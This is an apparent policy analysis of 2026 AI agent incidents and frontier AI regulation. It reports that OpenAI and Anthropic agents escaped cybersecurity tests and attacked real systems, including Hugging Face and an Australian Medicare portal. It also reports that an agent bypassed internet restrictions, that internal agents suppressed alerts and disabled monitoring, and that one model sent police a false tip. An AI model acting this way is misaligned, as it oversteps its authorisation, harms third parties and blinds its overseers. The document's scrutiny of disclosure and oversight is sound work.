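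A company that lists its shares in the US must publish audited accounts, its large commitments, its executives' pay and its dealings with insiders, and then report every quarter. Buyers can sue the company over a material falsehood in the original filing, even if it was an honest mistake. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic devoted 93 of its filing's 335 pages to risks, compared with 38 of more than 250 in the filing of Musk's SpaceX. Anthropic warned that AI might advance faster than the company's ability to evaluate and safeguard new models.

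These rules exist to protect investors. Chakravorti (2026) objects in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* that Anthropic wrote little about the risks to everyone else, and argues that AI needs a second kind of prospectus for them. The developer in the earlier example, which hid 50 bad safety tests out of 200, would have to reveal them to investors only if they mattered to the value of its shares. It might have to reveal a test that showed a likely lawsuit, but perhaps not one that showed a danger to people who could never trace the harm to the company.

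Going public exposes Anthropic to more pressure for returns, but its new shareholders can't take control, because holders of ordinary shares together have only 49.9% of the votes on general matters, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Anthropic also warned investors that its public purpose might lead it to delay or abandon profitable opportunities. That warning should make it harder for them to claim later that Anthropic deceived them if it delays such an opportunity for safety reasons. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for the shares because of the public purpose.

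Anthropic's spending commitments may put more pressure on it than its shareholders can. The company has agreed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Of that, $69.8 billion falls due within 12 months. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, and four such quarters would bring in $67.8 billion, slightly less than the payments due. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments before the offering, so it could afford a pause of some months. A pause of several years would be much harder to afford, because the company would owe the money whether or not it had a new model to sell.

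A falling share price would also hurt employees, who hold stock and whose support the founders would need to overrule the trust. Employees might therefore resist a costly safety decision more than they did when Anthropic was private, though their shares were valuable then too. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes expensive. The public benefit corporations that listed before Anthropic are far smaller and include an eyeglasses maker and an insurer, so they offer little guidance.

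OpenAI faces similar pressure even though it has not listed. The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026) reports that in September Altman ruled out a 2026 listing and cited safety. By December OpenAI also had financial reasons to wait. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20% below its internal forecast for the quarter, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*. It was also struggling to raise $20 billion from private investors, having first sought $30 billion at a higher valuation. These figures come from unnamed sources, whereas Anthropic had to publish the equivalent numbers itself, including a quarterly operating loss of $567 million.

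## How AI companies answered for the agent incidents of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have such large financial commitments that any halt in their work is expensive. Both companies still stopped some work in 2026, after their AI agents, programs that carry out long computer tasks with little supervision, entered other organisations' systems without permission. In the best-documented incidents, the agents were taking hacking tests that the companies use to measure how dangerous a new model is. The agents were supposed to attack practice targets, but they reached the open internet and attacked real systems.

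### Who found out, and when

| Incident | Event | Discovery | Disclosure | Who disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI's agents) | 11–13 July | By Hugging Face the same week, by OpenAI on 19–20 July | 16 July and 21 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| Three organisations (Anthropic's models) | From April | 24 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Australian Medicare portal (OpenAI's agents) | June | August | 10 September, to the Australian government | OpenAI |
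| Outside systems reached in tests (Meta's models) | Before late August | Before late August | Between mid-July and 26 August | Meta |

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, itself detected the intrusion. It reported the attack to law enforcement, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*, and announced it on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). OpenAI had not yet realised that the attacking agents were its own.

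OpenAI and the state of California give different accounts of how the company found out about the Hugging Face incident. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI says its own security alert on 19 July led its staff to make the connection a day later. California is suing OpenAI, and its Department of Justice says in *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face. Both versions are partly right, according to an OpenAI talk that Willison (2026) draws on in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. After its internal alert, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because of the attack.

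OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop its agents. In late May one of its teams saw agents using the internet when they weren't supposed to. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on duty decided the test could continue, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports. After agents caused an outage in early July, OpenAI repaired the damaged system and resumed testing. The managers who handled the outage didn't know the significance of what the other team had seen in May. The attack on Hugging Face began about six weeks after that team first saw the agents using the internet.

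Anthropic looked for similar incidents only after OpenAI's announcement. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it began reviewing 141,006 past test runs on 23 July and identified the three break-ins the next day. It notified the organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July. In the most serious case, a model reached a database holding several hundred rows of a company's real data. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact hadn't noticed anything, and might never have found out if Anthropic had not searched its records.

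In June, OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew about the access by August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, at least ten days later. Anthropic, by contrast, had taken three days to notify the organisations its models had entered.

The research group METR documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. According to reports in October, Anthropic's models tried to get into government websites, and one sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide.

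### What the companies stopped

Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious records. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, it said it had also paused some riskier kinds of training for several weeks.

OpenAI began shutting down the tests on 19 July. It locked away the model mainly responsible and delayed training its most advanced models. In *Path to Astra* (2026), it describes a two-week pause in training models for release and says it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It began releasing Astra on 3 September, just over six weeks after admitting responsibility for the attack and eight days after publishing its full technical report.

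A new incident on 20 September led to a broader pause. An agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI then suspended other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they could operate software tools. Later that month, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. By November, the release of GPT-6.2 Astra was also uncertain, according to Inc. Russia, though OpenAI had not confirmed a link to the incidents.

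These decisions slowed OpenAI while it was racing several competitors, and no court had ordered them. Some of the pressure came from inside the industry, where employees signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier* and executives, including Amodei, called for slower development. The letter's effect is hard to judge because OpenAI also faced investigations and had its own reasons to fear another attack. Agents had broken into OpenAI's internal systems as well as Hugging Face's, and could read 956 stored secrets there. Losing control of its own network gives a company a selfish reason to stop, which it may lack when only others are harmed.

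Investors don't seem to have punished Anthropic much. Less than four months after it disclosed its break-ins, they bought its shares in a record public offering. They might have paid more without the incidents, but the offering gives other companies little reason to expect honest disclosure to ruin them.

### What outside investigators could see

On 26 August the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research published an independent report on the Hugging Face attack. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) say they worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. They state that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

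OpenAI asked the investigators to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out. That period includes the attack but not the warnings of May and June or the week in which OpenAI worked out that it was responsible. The investigators could therefore explain what the agents had done, but the public has only OpenAI's account of how its managers missed the signs.

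To its credit, OpenAI admits to those missed warnings in its own report, but readers can't check whether it admits to all of them. When *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* was posted on the LessWrong forum, one commenter praised the investigators but criticized OpenAI for taking credit for an independent investigation while imposing very restrictive terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes, and suggested that the law should require it after sufficiently serious incidents. The comparison is a good one because an airline can't tell crash investigators to examine the last ten minutes of a flight and ignore the maintenance records.

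Anthropic and METR discussed a broader review that would include access to all the transcripts of Anthropic's incidents. In November OpenAI announced a pilot programme that lets four outside groups study its models, training data and monitoring systems. One group, Apollo Research, may look only at models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold material for security reasons or to protect its intellectual property.

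Better access for outsiders matters more if the companies can't fully monitor their own agents. METR told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026). In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

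### The official inquiries

State attorneys general were the first to act. In early August, a group of 15 led by Brenna Bird of Iowa told OpenAI to preserve everything related to the attack and said the company might have broken state and federal law (MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026)). Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI later that month. California opened a formal investigation in August and served its own subpoena around the end of September.

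OpenAI made binding security commitments when California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, approved its restructuring, according to Politico reporting relayed in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Bonta had no such commitments from Anthropic, although his office was also examining that company.

Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI in September. The FTC's investigation became public at the end of that month, and in October the agency sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. It wanted marketing material and documents about security incidents and safeguards, and it planned to question the companies' top executives, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. The FTC generally can't fine a company the first time it deceives consumers, but it can impose an order and then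 fine the company for breaking it.

Australia's parliament held a hearing on the Medicare incident. A parliamentary committee can embarrass a company by questioning it in public, but it can't fine the company for the intrusion.

On 16 November California became the first state to sue over the attacks. It accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about the safety of its tests and of creating a public nuisance, meaning a danger or disturbance that affects a whole community. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that this is more than the company or outside researchers had made public. The number covers every loss of control that OpenAI reported, and these were not necessarily all cyberattacks.

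In late July, OpenAI (2026) had publicly reported "a small number of cases" in which its models had used exposed credentials to enter accounts on other services. That category is narrower than loss of control, and OpenAI was still reviewing its records, so the two statements don't prove that it lied. Still, only a state with subpoena power obtained the larger figure. California says that even then the company answered with "just a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI replies that it has cooperated and that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major developer has found.

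California wants the court to order safer testing, take any profits OpenAI made through the alleged misconduct, and fine each defendant $2,500 per violation (IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*). If the court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, the penalties would total $400,000. OpenAI, with revenue of about $50 billion a year, takes in that much in a little over four minutes. The total could be very large if the court counted violations differently, for example by the number of consumers OpenAI misled. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than a fine.

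When California sued OpenAI, four months after the attack, no court had ruled on whether the company had broken the law. Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности* reports that the consumer group Public Citizen and other nonprofits had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX a few days earlier, asking for a halt to AI development. On 18 November Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, confirmed a criminal investigation of OpenAI and other AI companies over signs that agents had entered banks' networks. Soha's *Arizona điều tra OpenAI về AI agent tự hành* (2026) reports that she had not yet decided whether to bring charges.

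### Fast correction or selective disclosure?

The companies' defenders can point to the speed of the response. Anthropic stopped its tests the same day it saw a problem, and OpenAI stopped its tests before it knew whose systems its agents had entered. Both then gave up weeks of valuable work. Australia, by comparison, took more than four years to stop using Robodebt's unlawful method, and the bulk collection of phone records continued for more than two years after the leak. The companies also published damaging facts about themselves. Anthropic did so even though it had commercial reasons to keep quiet, since its victims had not complained and it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

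However, those comparisons count time only from when the company decided that something was wrong. Anthropic's first break-in went unnoticed for about three months, and OpenAI's agents misbehaved for roughly two months before it stopped the tests. The public learned almost everything it did afterwards because one victim, Hugging Face, happened to be good at detecting intruders. Hugging Face's announcement came before OpenAI's, and OpenAI's prompted Anthropic's search. OpenAI's separate alert on 19 July might have uncovered the attack anyway, but nobody outside OpenAI could have ensured that the company told the public.

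No regulator had a standing right to read AI companies' test records, whereas inspectors stationed at a commercial nuclear reactor can read the operator's. Reuters reported in *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* that AI companies have often disclosed such breakouts weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers discovered them. On 16 September OpenAI promised to disclose incidents even when it was unsure of their significance. Two months later, California alleged in its complaint that the company was still withholding many incidents. Laws that require incident reports help, but only with incidents that a company notices and recognises as serious.

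Both descriptions seem largely accurate. The companies responded quickly to danger once they saw it, and they controlled most of what everyone else saw. The pauses are good evidence that companies yield to pressure, but they do little to show that the pressure comes in time. Outsiders also can't tell whether the pauses lasted long enough, because the companies decided when it was safe to restart and had an interest in restarting.

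### Would a government programme have had to tell anyone?

If the US government had been running the same tests in a national AI programme, Hugging Face would still have caught the intruder and could still have announced the attack, but it might never have learned who was behind it.

A civilian agency doing unclassified work would have had some duty to report, because federal agencies must tell Congress within seven days of concluding that they have had a major information-security incident. The report wouldn't necessarily be public, but the agency's inspector general could investigate and journalists could request the records. The reporting rule is designed mainly to protect the government's own systems and data, so it would apply more clearly to the agents that broke into their own developer's network than to the ones that broke into Hugging Face.

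Governments would probably classify at least some of a programme they regard as part of a race with China. US intelligence agencies must keep the congressional intelligence committees informed of their activities, including significant failures. But freedom-of-information law exempts properly classified records, and members of Congress might, like Wyden, know about the incidents but be forbidden to describe them.

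The NSA has also had to decide whether to disclose secret flaws in other people's software. It reportedly used one in Microsoft Windows for more than five years, and warned Microsoft only after learning that someone might have stolen its hacking tool. In May 2017, two months after Microsoft released a fix, criminals used the stolen tool in the WannaCry attack, which hit more than 200,000 computers and disrupted British hospitals. By the time OpenAI disclosed the attack involving its agents, it had already told the software's maker about the previously unknown flaw they used to reach the internet. Unlike OpenAI, the NSA collects such flaws for spying, which gives it a reason to keep them secret.

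The legal consequences would also have been weaker. The FTC has no authority over federal agencies, and California couldn't have sought civil penalties from one unless Congress had clearly waived the government's immunity. Hugging Face could have tried to sue for damages under the Federal Tort Claims Act, which allows some negligence claims against the government. The government would probably have replied that how to test its models was a policy decision, and the act doesn't allow lawsuits over policy decisions.

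A US agency in OpenAI's position would have had a diplomatic reason to warn Australia, a close intelligence partner, about the Medicare intrusion before Australian officials discovered it. The agency might have told them sooner than OpenAI did. But it would probably have told them privately, and the two governments could then have agreed to keep the intrusion from the public in both countries.

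## Laws on frontier AI, whom they bind and who shapes them

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, one American law on frontier AI safety, California's Senate Bill 53, was already in force. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the first of its kind in the country. New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws, and the European Union's AI Act covers the same companies. Outside China, these are the main statutes that bind frontier developers.

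| Law | What it requires | Largest penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Publish and follow a safety framework, summarise risk tests at each release, report critical incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Much the same, but report incidents within 72 hours and register with the state | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 1 January 2027 |
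| SB 315 (Illinois) | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 1 January 2027, audits from 2028 |
| SB 813 (California) | Nothing. Developers may hire an auditor that the state has approved | None | 1 January 2027, approval criteria due by January 2028 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Document the model, summarise its training data and respect copyright. For the most powerful models, also test for serious risks, report incidents and keep the model secure | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 2 August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

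### What developers must do

SB 53 applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish a framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risk and how they respond to the results. The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

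California can fine a company for breaking its own framework, so a promise in the framework is binding until the company removes it. But a company may change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. If Anthropic had put its pledge to pause into such a framework, it could still have dropped the pledge in February 2026.

It is doubtful that SB 53 required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this behavior and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents did escape from their test, but lawyers could dispute whether the agents deceived OpenAI and what the test was designed to provoke. California's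 lawsuit avoids part of this problem, because its main accusations are that OpenAI misled the public and created a public nuisance.

California exempts companies' mandatory incident reports from its public records law, so the public will see only an anonymised summary each year. Employees who assess risks can take their concerns to the attorney general and can sue if the company retaliates. New York and Illinois don't give private citizens the right to sue over violations, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

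New York's law is stricter than California's in a few respects. The final text, published by the New York State Senate, requires large developers to name their main owners and pay for the office that oversees them. However, it doesn't protect whistleblowers, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

The yearly audit in Illinois is the most important addition, because an outsider checks whether the developer follows its framework. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires one. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026), so a developer is unlikely to leave Illinois to avoid its auditors.

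California's newer law, SB 813, lets AI developers decide whether to be audited. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires a state agency to approve "independent verification organizations" but expressly does not require developers to hire one. The auditors may take market-rate fees from the company they examine, provided the fee doesn't depend on the result. The Office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary. A developer does have one reason to volunteer, which is that the audit is relevant evidence if someone later sues over harm from its AI, though it doesn't settle the case.

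The EU's heavier duties start at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission can also demand documents, test a model itself and require a company to take it off the market. None of the three state attorneys general can order a model's removal under these laws.

### Which penalty could change a decision

For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, roughly OpenAI's, California's maximum fine of $1 million is 0.002% of that revenue, or about ten and a half minutes' worth. The EU's maximum is $1.5 billion, or 11 days' worth.

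Suppose two more weeks of safety tests would cost this company $200 million in delayed sales. It estimates a 20% chance that a regulator would catch it skipping the tests and impose the maximum fine. The expected EU fine is $300 million, so the company runs the tests. The expected Californian fine is $200,000, a thousandth of what the tests cost, so California would have to find about a thousand violations to make the company run them.

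Regulators rarely impose the maximum, though. The EU's data protection law allows fines of up to 4% of turnover, but the largest so far is the €1.2 billion that Ireland's regulator imposed on Meta in 2023, about 1% of Meta's turnover. If our company expected an AI fine of 1% of turnover, the expected cost would be $100 million and it would skip the tests after all.

The American fines may therefore matter mostly for the publicity they bring. A court ruling that a company lied about its safety tests could drive away customers and help investors sue. That would cost the company more than the fine, but an attorney general would first have to find the lie and bring the case.

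### Whom the laws leave out

New York's RAISE Act would not apply if the US government trained the same model, because only a "person" can be a frontier developer under the Act, and it limits that term to individuals and nongovernmental organisations. The Act also exempts Empire AI, a research computing consortium that the state helped to create. Both New York and California exclude "lawful activity of the federal government" from their definitions of catastrophic risk.

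A state would struggle to regulate a federal laboratory, as Ohio found with a federal uranium plant. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a private developer's federal contract. If a Pentagon contract forbade a company to disclose certain safety tests, California probably couldn't fine the company for omitting them from its public report.

The EU exemption is broader. Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes AI systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", regardless of the type of organisation involved. If a company builds a targeting system only for an army, both are exempt for that system. If the company sells the same system to an ordinary police force, the act applies to that use.

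The exemption has a legal basis in the EU's treaties, which leave national security to member states. The act's preamble also says that international law is a better framework for regulating lethal force. Armies must obey the laws of war, and national courts may be able to hear complaints, but neither lets the AI Act's inspectors examine an army's system before the army uses it.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024, and the United States is among the signatories. The convention is aimed first at public authorities, but it does not fill the gap because Article 3 places national defence entirely outside its scope. Article 3 also says that a country "shall not be required" to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security. Such activities should still respect human rights law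 and democratic institutions, but the convention provides no fines for a country that ignores this.

Public bodies can also face lower fines where the EU act does apply. A company that uses AI in a way the act bans, such as social scoring, can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its turnover. An EU institution can be fined at most €1.5 million for the same use. Each member state decides how far its regulators may fine its own public authorities, so whether a tax office can be fined, as the Dutch one was, depends on the country.

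### The US government's rules for its own AI

American civilian agencies take most of their AI rules from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises them. Its April 2025 memorandum M-25-21 covers "high-impact" AI, such as a system whose output largely decides whether someone receives a benefit. An agency must test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects, train the staff who operate it and monitor it afterwards. Such an assessment might have exposed the flaw in Robodebt's averaging before the first bill went out, though officials could have argued that so simple a formula wasn't AI.

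The president can change these rules at any time. President Joe Biden's version, which had stronger language on rights and safety, lasted just over a year before the Trump administration replaced it. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a required practice after finding that following it would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical work. The officer must report the waiver to OMB, which also answers to the president.

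Outsiders can't enforce the memorandum directly. Trump's executive order behind it says, as such orders usually do, that it creates no right enforceable in court. A person who loses a benefit can still sue on other grounds, for example that the decision was arbitrary or that she was denied a fair hearing, but the agency's failure to test its software would not be enough by itself to prove the decision unlawful.

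Congress has at least required most agencies to publish yearly lists of their AI uses. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, examined 20 of these lists and found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15.

Different rules cover national security. The Biden administration's October 2024 framework prohibited, among other things, tracking people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but let the deputy secretary waive its special review of new weapons when there was an urgent military need. These rules may be sensible, but officials can withdraw them as easily as Google withdrew its weapons pledge, and may be able to do so without telling the public if the replacement is classified.

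A legislature can bind a government more firmly, because a governor can't cancel a law with a memo. AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026) reports that a Texas law, in force since January 2026, requires state agencies to tell people when they are dealing with AI.

### How the state laws became weaker

California's legislature passed a much stronger frontier AI bill, SB 1047, in 2024. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic obtained amendments and then told Governor Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. He vetoed the bill that September, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.

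SB 1047 would have required yearly independent audits and incident reports within 72 hours. Its penalties could have reached 10% of the cost of a model's computing power for a first violation and 30% for later ones. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* compares these penalties with SB 53's $1 million limit. For a model that cost $1 billion in computing, the maximum penalties under SB 1047 would have been $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for later ones.

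New York followed a similar course. Its legislature approved penalties of $10 million and $30 million, but the enacted law sets them at $1 million and $3 million. Governor Kathy Hochul pressed hard for lower fines, according to the New York Law Journal (2025), which calls the remaining stakes "modest". Both governors moved the laws in the direction that most of the companies wanted, but this doesn't prove that companies dictated the terms, because the governors had their own reasons to worry about driving away an important industry.

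### Attempts to override the states from Washington

Many companies would prefer one federal law to fifty state laws. Congress can grant this through preemption, in which federal law displaces state law on the same subject. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) reports that major technology firms increasingly lobbied for preemption. Supporters argue that differing state rules slow innovation and help China.

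The argument that state AI laws form a patchwork is reasonable for laws on chatbots, hiring or discrimination, which vary widely. It is weaker for frontier safety laws, because New York rewrote its law to match California's, and Illinois built on both.

The Senate rejected a broad ban on state AI laws 99 to 1 in 2025. The Trump administration then tried to act without Congress. That December, Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband funds from states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the FTC claimed in a proposed policy statement that federal law already overrides some state AI rules. The privacy group EPIC replied that neither the president nor the FTC has that power, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

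EPIC may be right about the law, but the pressure still seems to have had an effect. In 2024, Colorado passed a law against discrimination by AI systems. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department both sued over it, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced it with a weaker law based mainly on notifying people. The lawsuits weren't the only cause, since Governor Jared Polis had signed the original with reservations and legislators had already delayed it.

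Preemption can come with strict rules. In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan drafted a House bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI development for three years. In return, the largest developers would have had to admit licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation per day. A year-long violation could have cost $365 million, or 0.7% of our company's turnover and 365 times California's limit.

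Obernolte and Trahan later introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would stop states from imposing new requirements on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. After the November elections, Trahan began rewriting it so that states could keep any law stricter than the federal one. Politico reported that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

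The Democrats will hold majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. If Trump vetoed the new version, they would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and as many as 31 in the House to override him, assuming every member voted.

### Money in the 2026 elections

Two political networks with money from the AI industry tried to influence who would write these laws. Leading the Future wants light federal regulation. Its donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stricter regulation, and one of its groups got half of its $80 million from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026).

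Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of the 48 congressional candidates it backed won, with two more races still undecided, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). Public First spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates won. These success rates of 85% and 59% are weak evidence of the networks' influence, because Leading the Future gave money to many candidates in safe seats.

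Results in the contested races were mixed. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, lost a Democratic primary for the House in June after Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, even though Public First had spent $15 million for him. Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, won a House seat with Public First's help, as did Manny Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's original law. In South Carolina, the Republican senator Darline Graham lost despite more than $4 million from the anti-regulation side.

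The industry's wealthiest donors did poorly overall. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Andreessen and Horowitz contributed $116 million, mainly to Republicans, and Brockman and his wife $50 million. Musk spent about $224 million in Texas alone, where Democrats won almost every statewide race. In an exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Voters had many other reasons to reject Republicans that year, but the results suggest that money can't easily protect candidates once the public is worried about AI.

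### The delay in Europe

In July 2026 the EU also postponed its rules for "high-risk" AI, such as systems that screen job applicants. Their start date moved from August 2026 to December 2027, or from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. More than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause in 2025. They had a fair argument, because the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late.

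High-risk AI also includes systems that help governments decide who receives welfare benefits or asylum, so the delay gives government agencies the same extra time as companies. The separate duties for general-purpose models kept their original dates.

### Is this regulatory capture?

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), the Harvard professors Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a demanding test for capture, which requires more than successful lobbying. Regulation must repeatedly turn away from the public interest and toward the industry's, and the industry must have intended this and acted to cause it. AI policy easily meets the requirements of intent and action. It is harder to show that lobbying caused the change, since a legislator may weaken a bill because he sincerely thinks the bill would do harm.

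Kevin Wei and three colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts were most worried that industry influence would lead to weak regulation, no regulation, or regulation that stressed some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions officials consider. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, and ten mentioned influence over academic research. The interviews help explain how industry might capture regulators, though they can't measure how common this is.

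The state laws offer some evidence that companies set the agenda. Their central requirement is a safety framework, and the California and New York legislatures both noted in their laws that the major developers had already adopted such frameworks voluntarily. The companies had in effect designed the rule before the states imposed it. This isn't necessarily bad, since the laws require the same of competitors that never adopted a framework, and make it harder for the major developers to abandon theirs quietly. But the laws contain few measures that would seriously restrict the companies, and companies rarely volunteer for such measures.

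Another theory is that companies seek regulation to keep out competitors, as the economist George Stigler argued of other industries in 1971. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of this in 2025. FTC chairman Ferguson has warned that companies may use safety concerns to build an anti-competitive "moat", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). This accusation doesn't fit the state laws well, because their most expensive duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, not to small competitors.

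There is also good evidence that companies have not completely captured the lawmaking process. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before Newsom signed it, and OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support for the final RAISE Act. France, Germany and Italy argued in late 2023 that developers of general-purpose models should regulate themselves through codes of conduct, which suited Mistral, but the EU's AI Act included binding duties anyway. The Senate voted 99 to 1 against preemption after technology companies had lobbied for it.

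The disagreement among developers gives legislators some room to act, since one company may support a safety bill that another lobbies against. But NDTV Profit describes both election networks as promoters of AI. People who want AI development to stop have no comparable funding, nor do most people whom AI systems might harm. A government that owned shares in a developer would have a reason to favour lenient rules even if no company lobbied for them.

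### Voluntary review and the White House accord

The federal government's main steps in 2026 did not require companies to do anything. In June, Trump ordered officials to set up a voluntary system for examining frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Officials examined OpenAI's Astra under this system. The process is unpublished, and outsiders can't tell whether an examination has ever delayed or changed a release.

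On 29 September, Trump and executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to set up internal controls to stop its models from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems, and a team to check that the controls work. Each also promised to hire an outside auditor and have an independent committee of its board review the findings. The companies agreed that the measures could later become law, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*.

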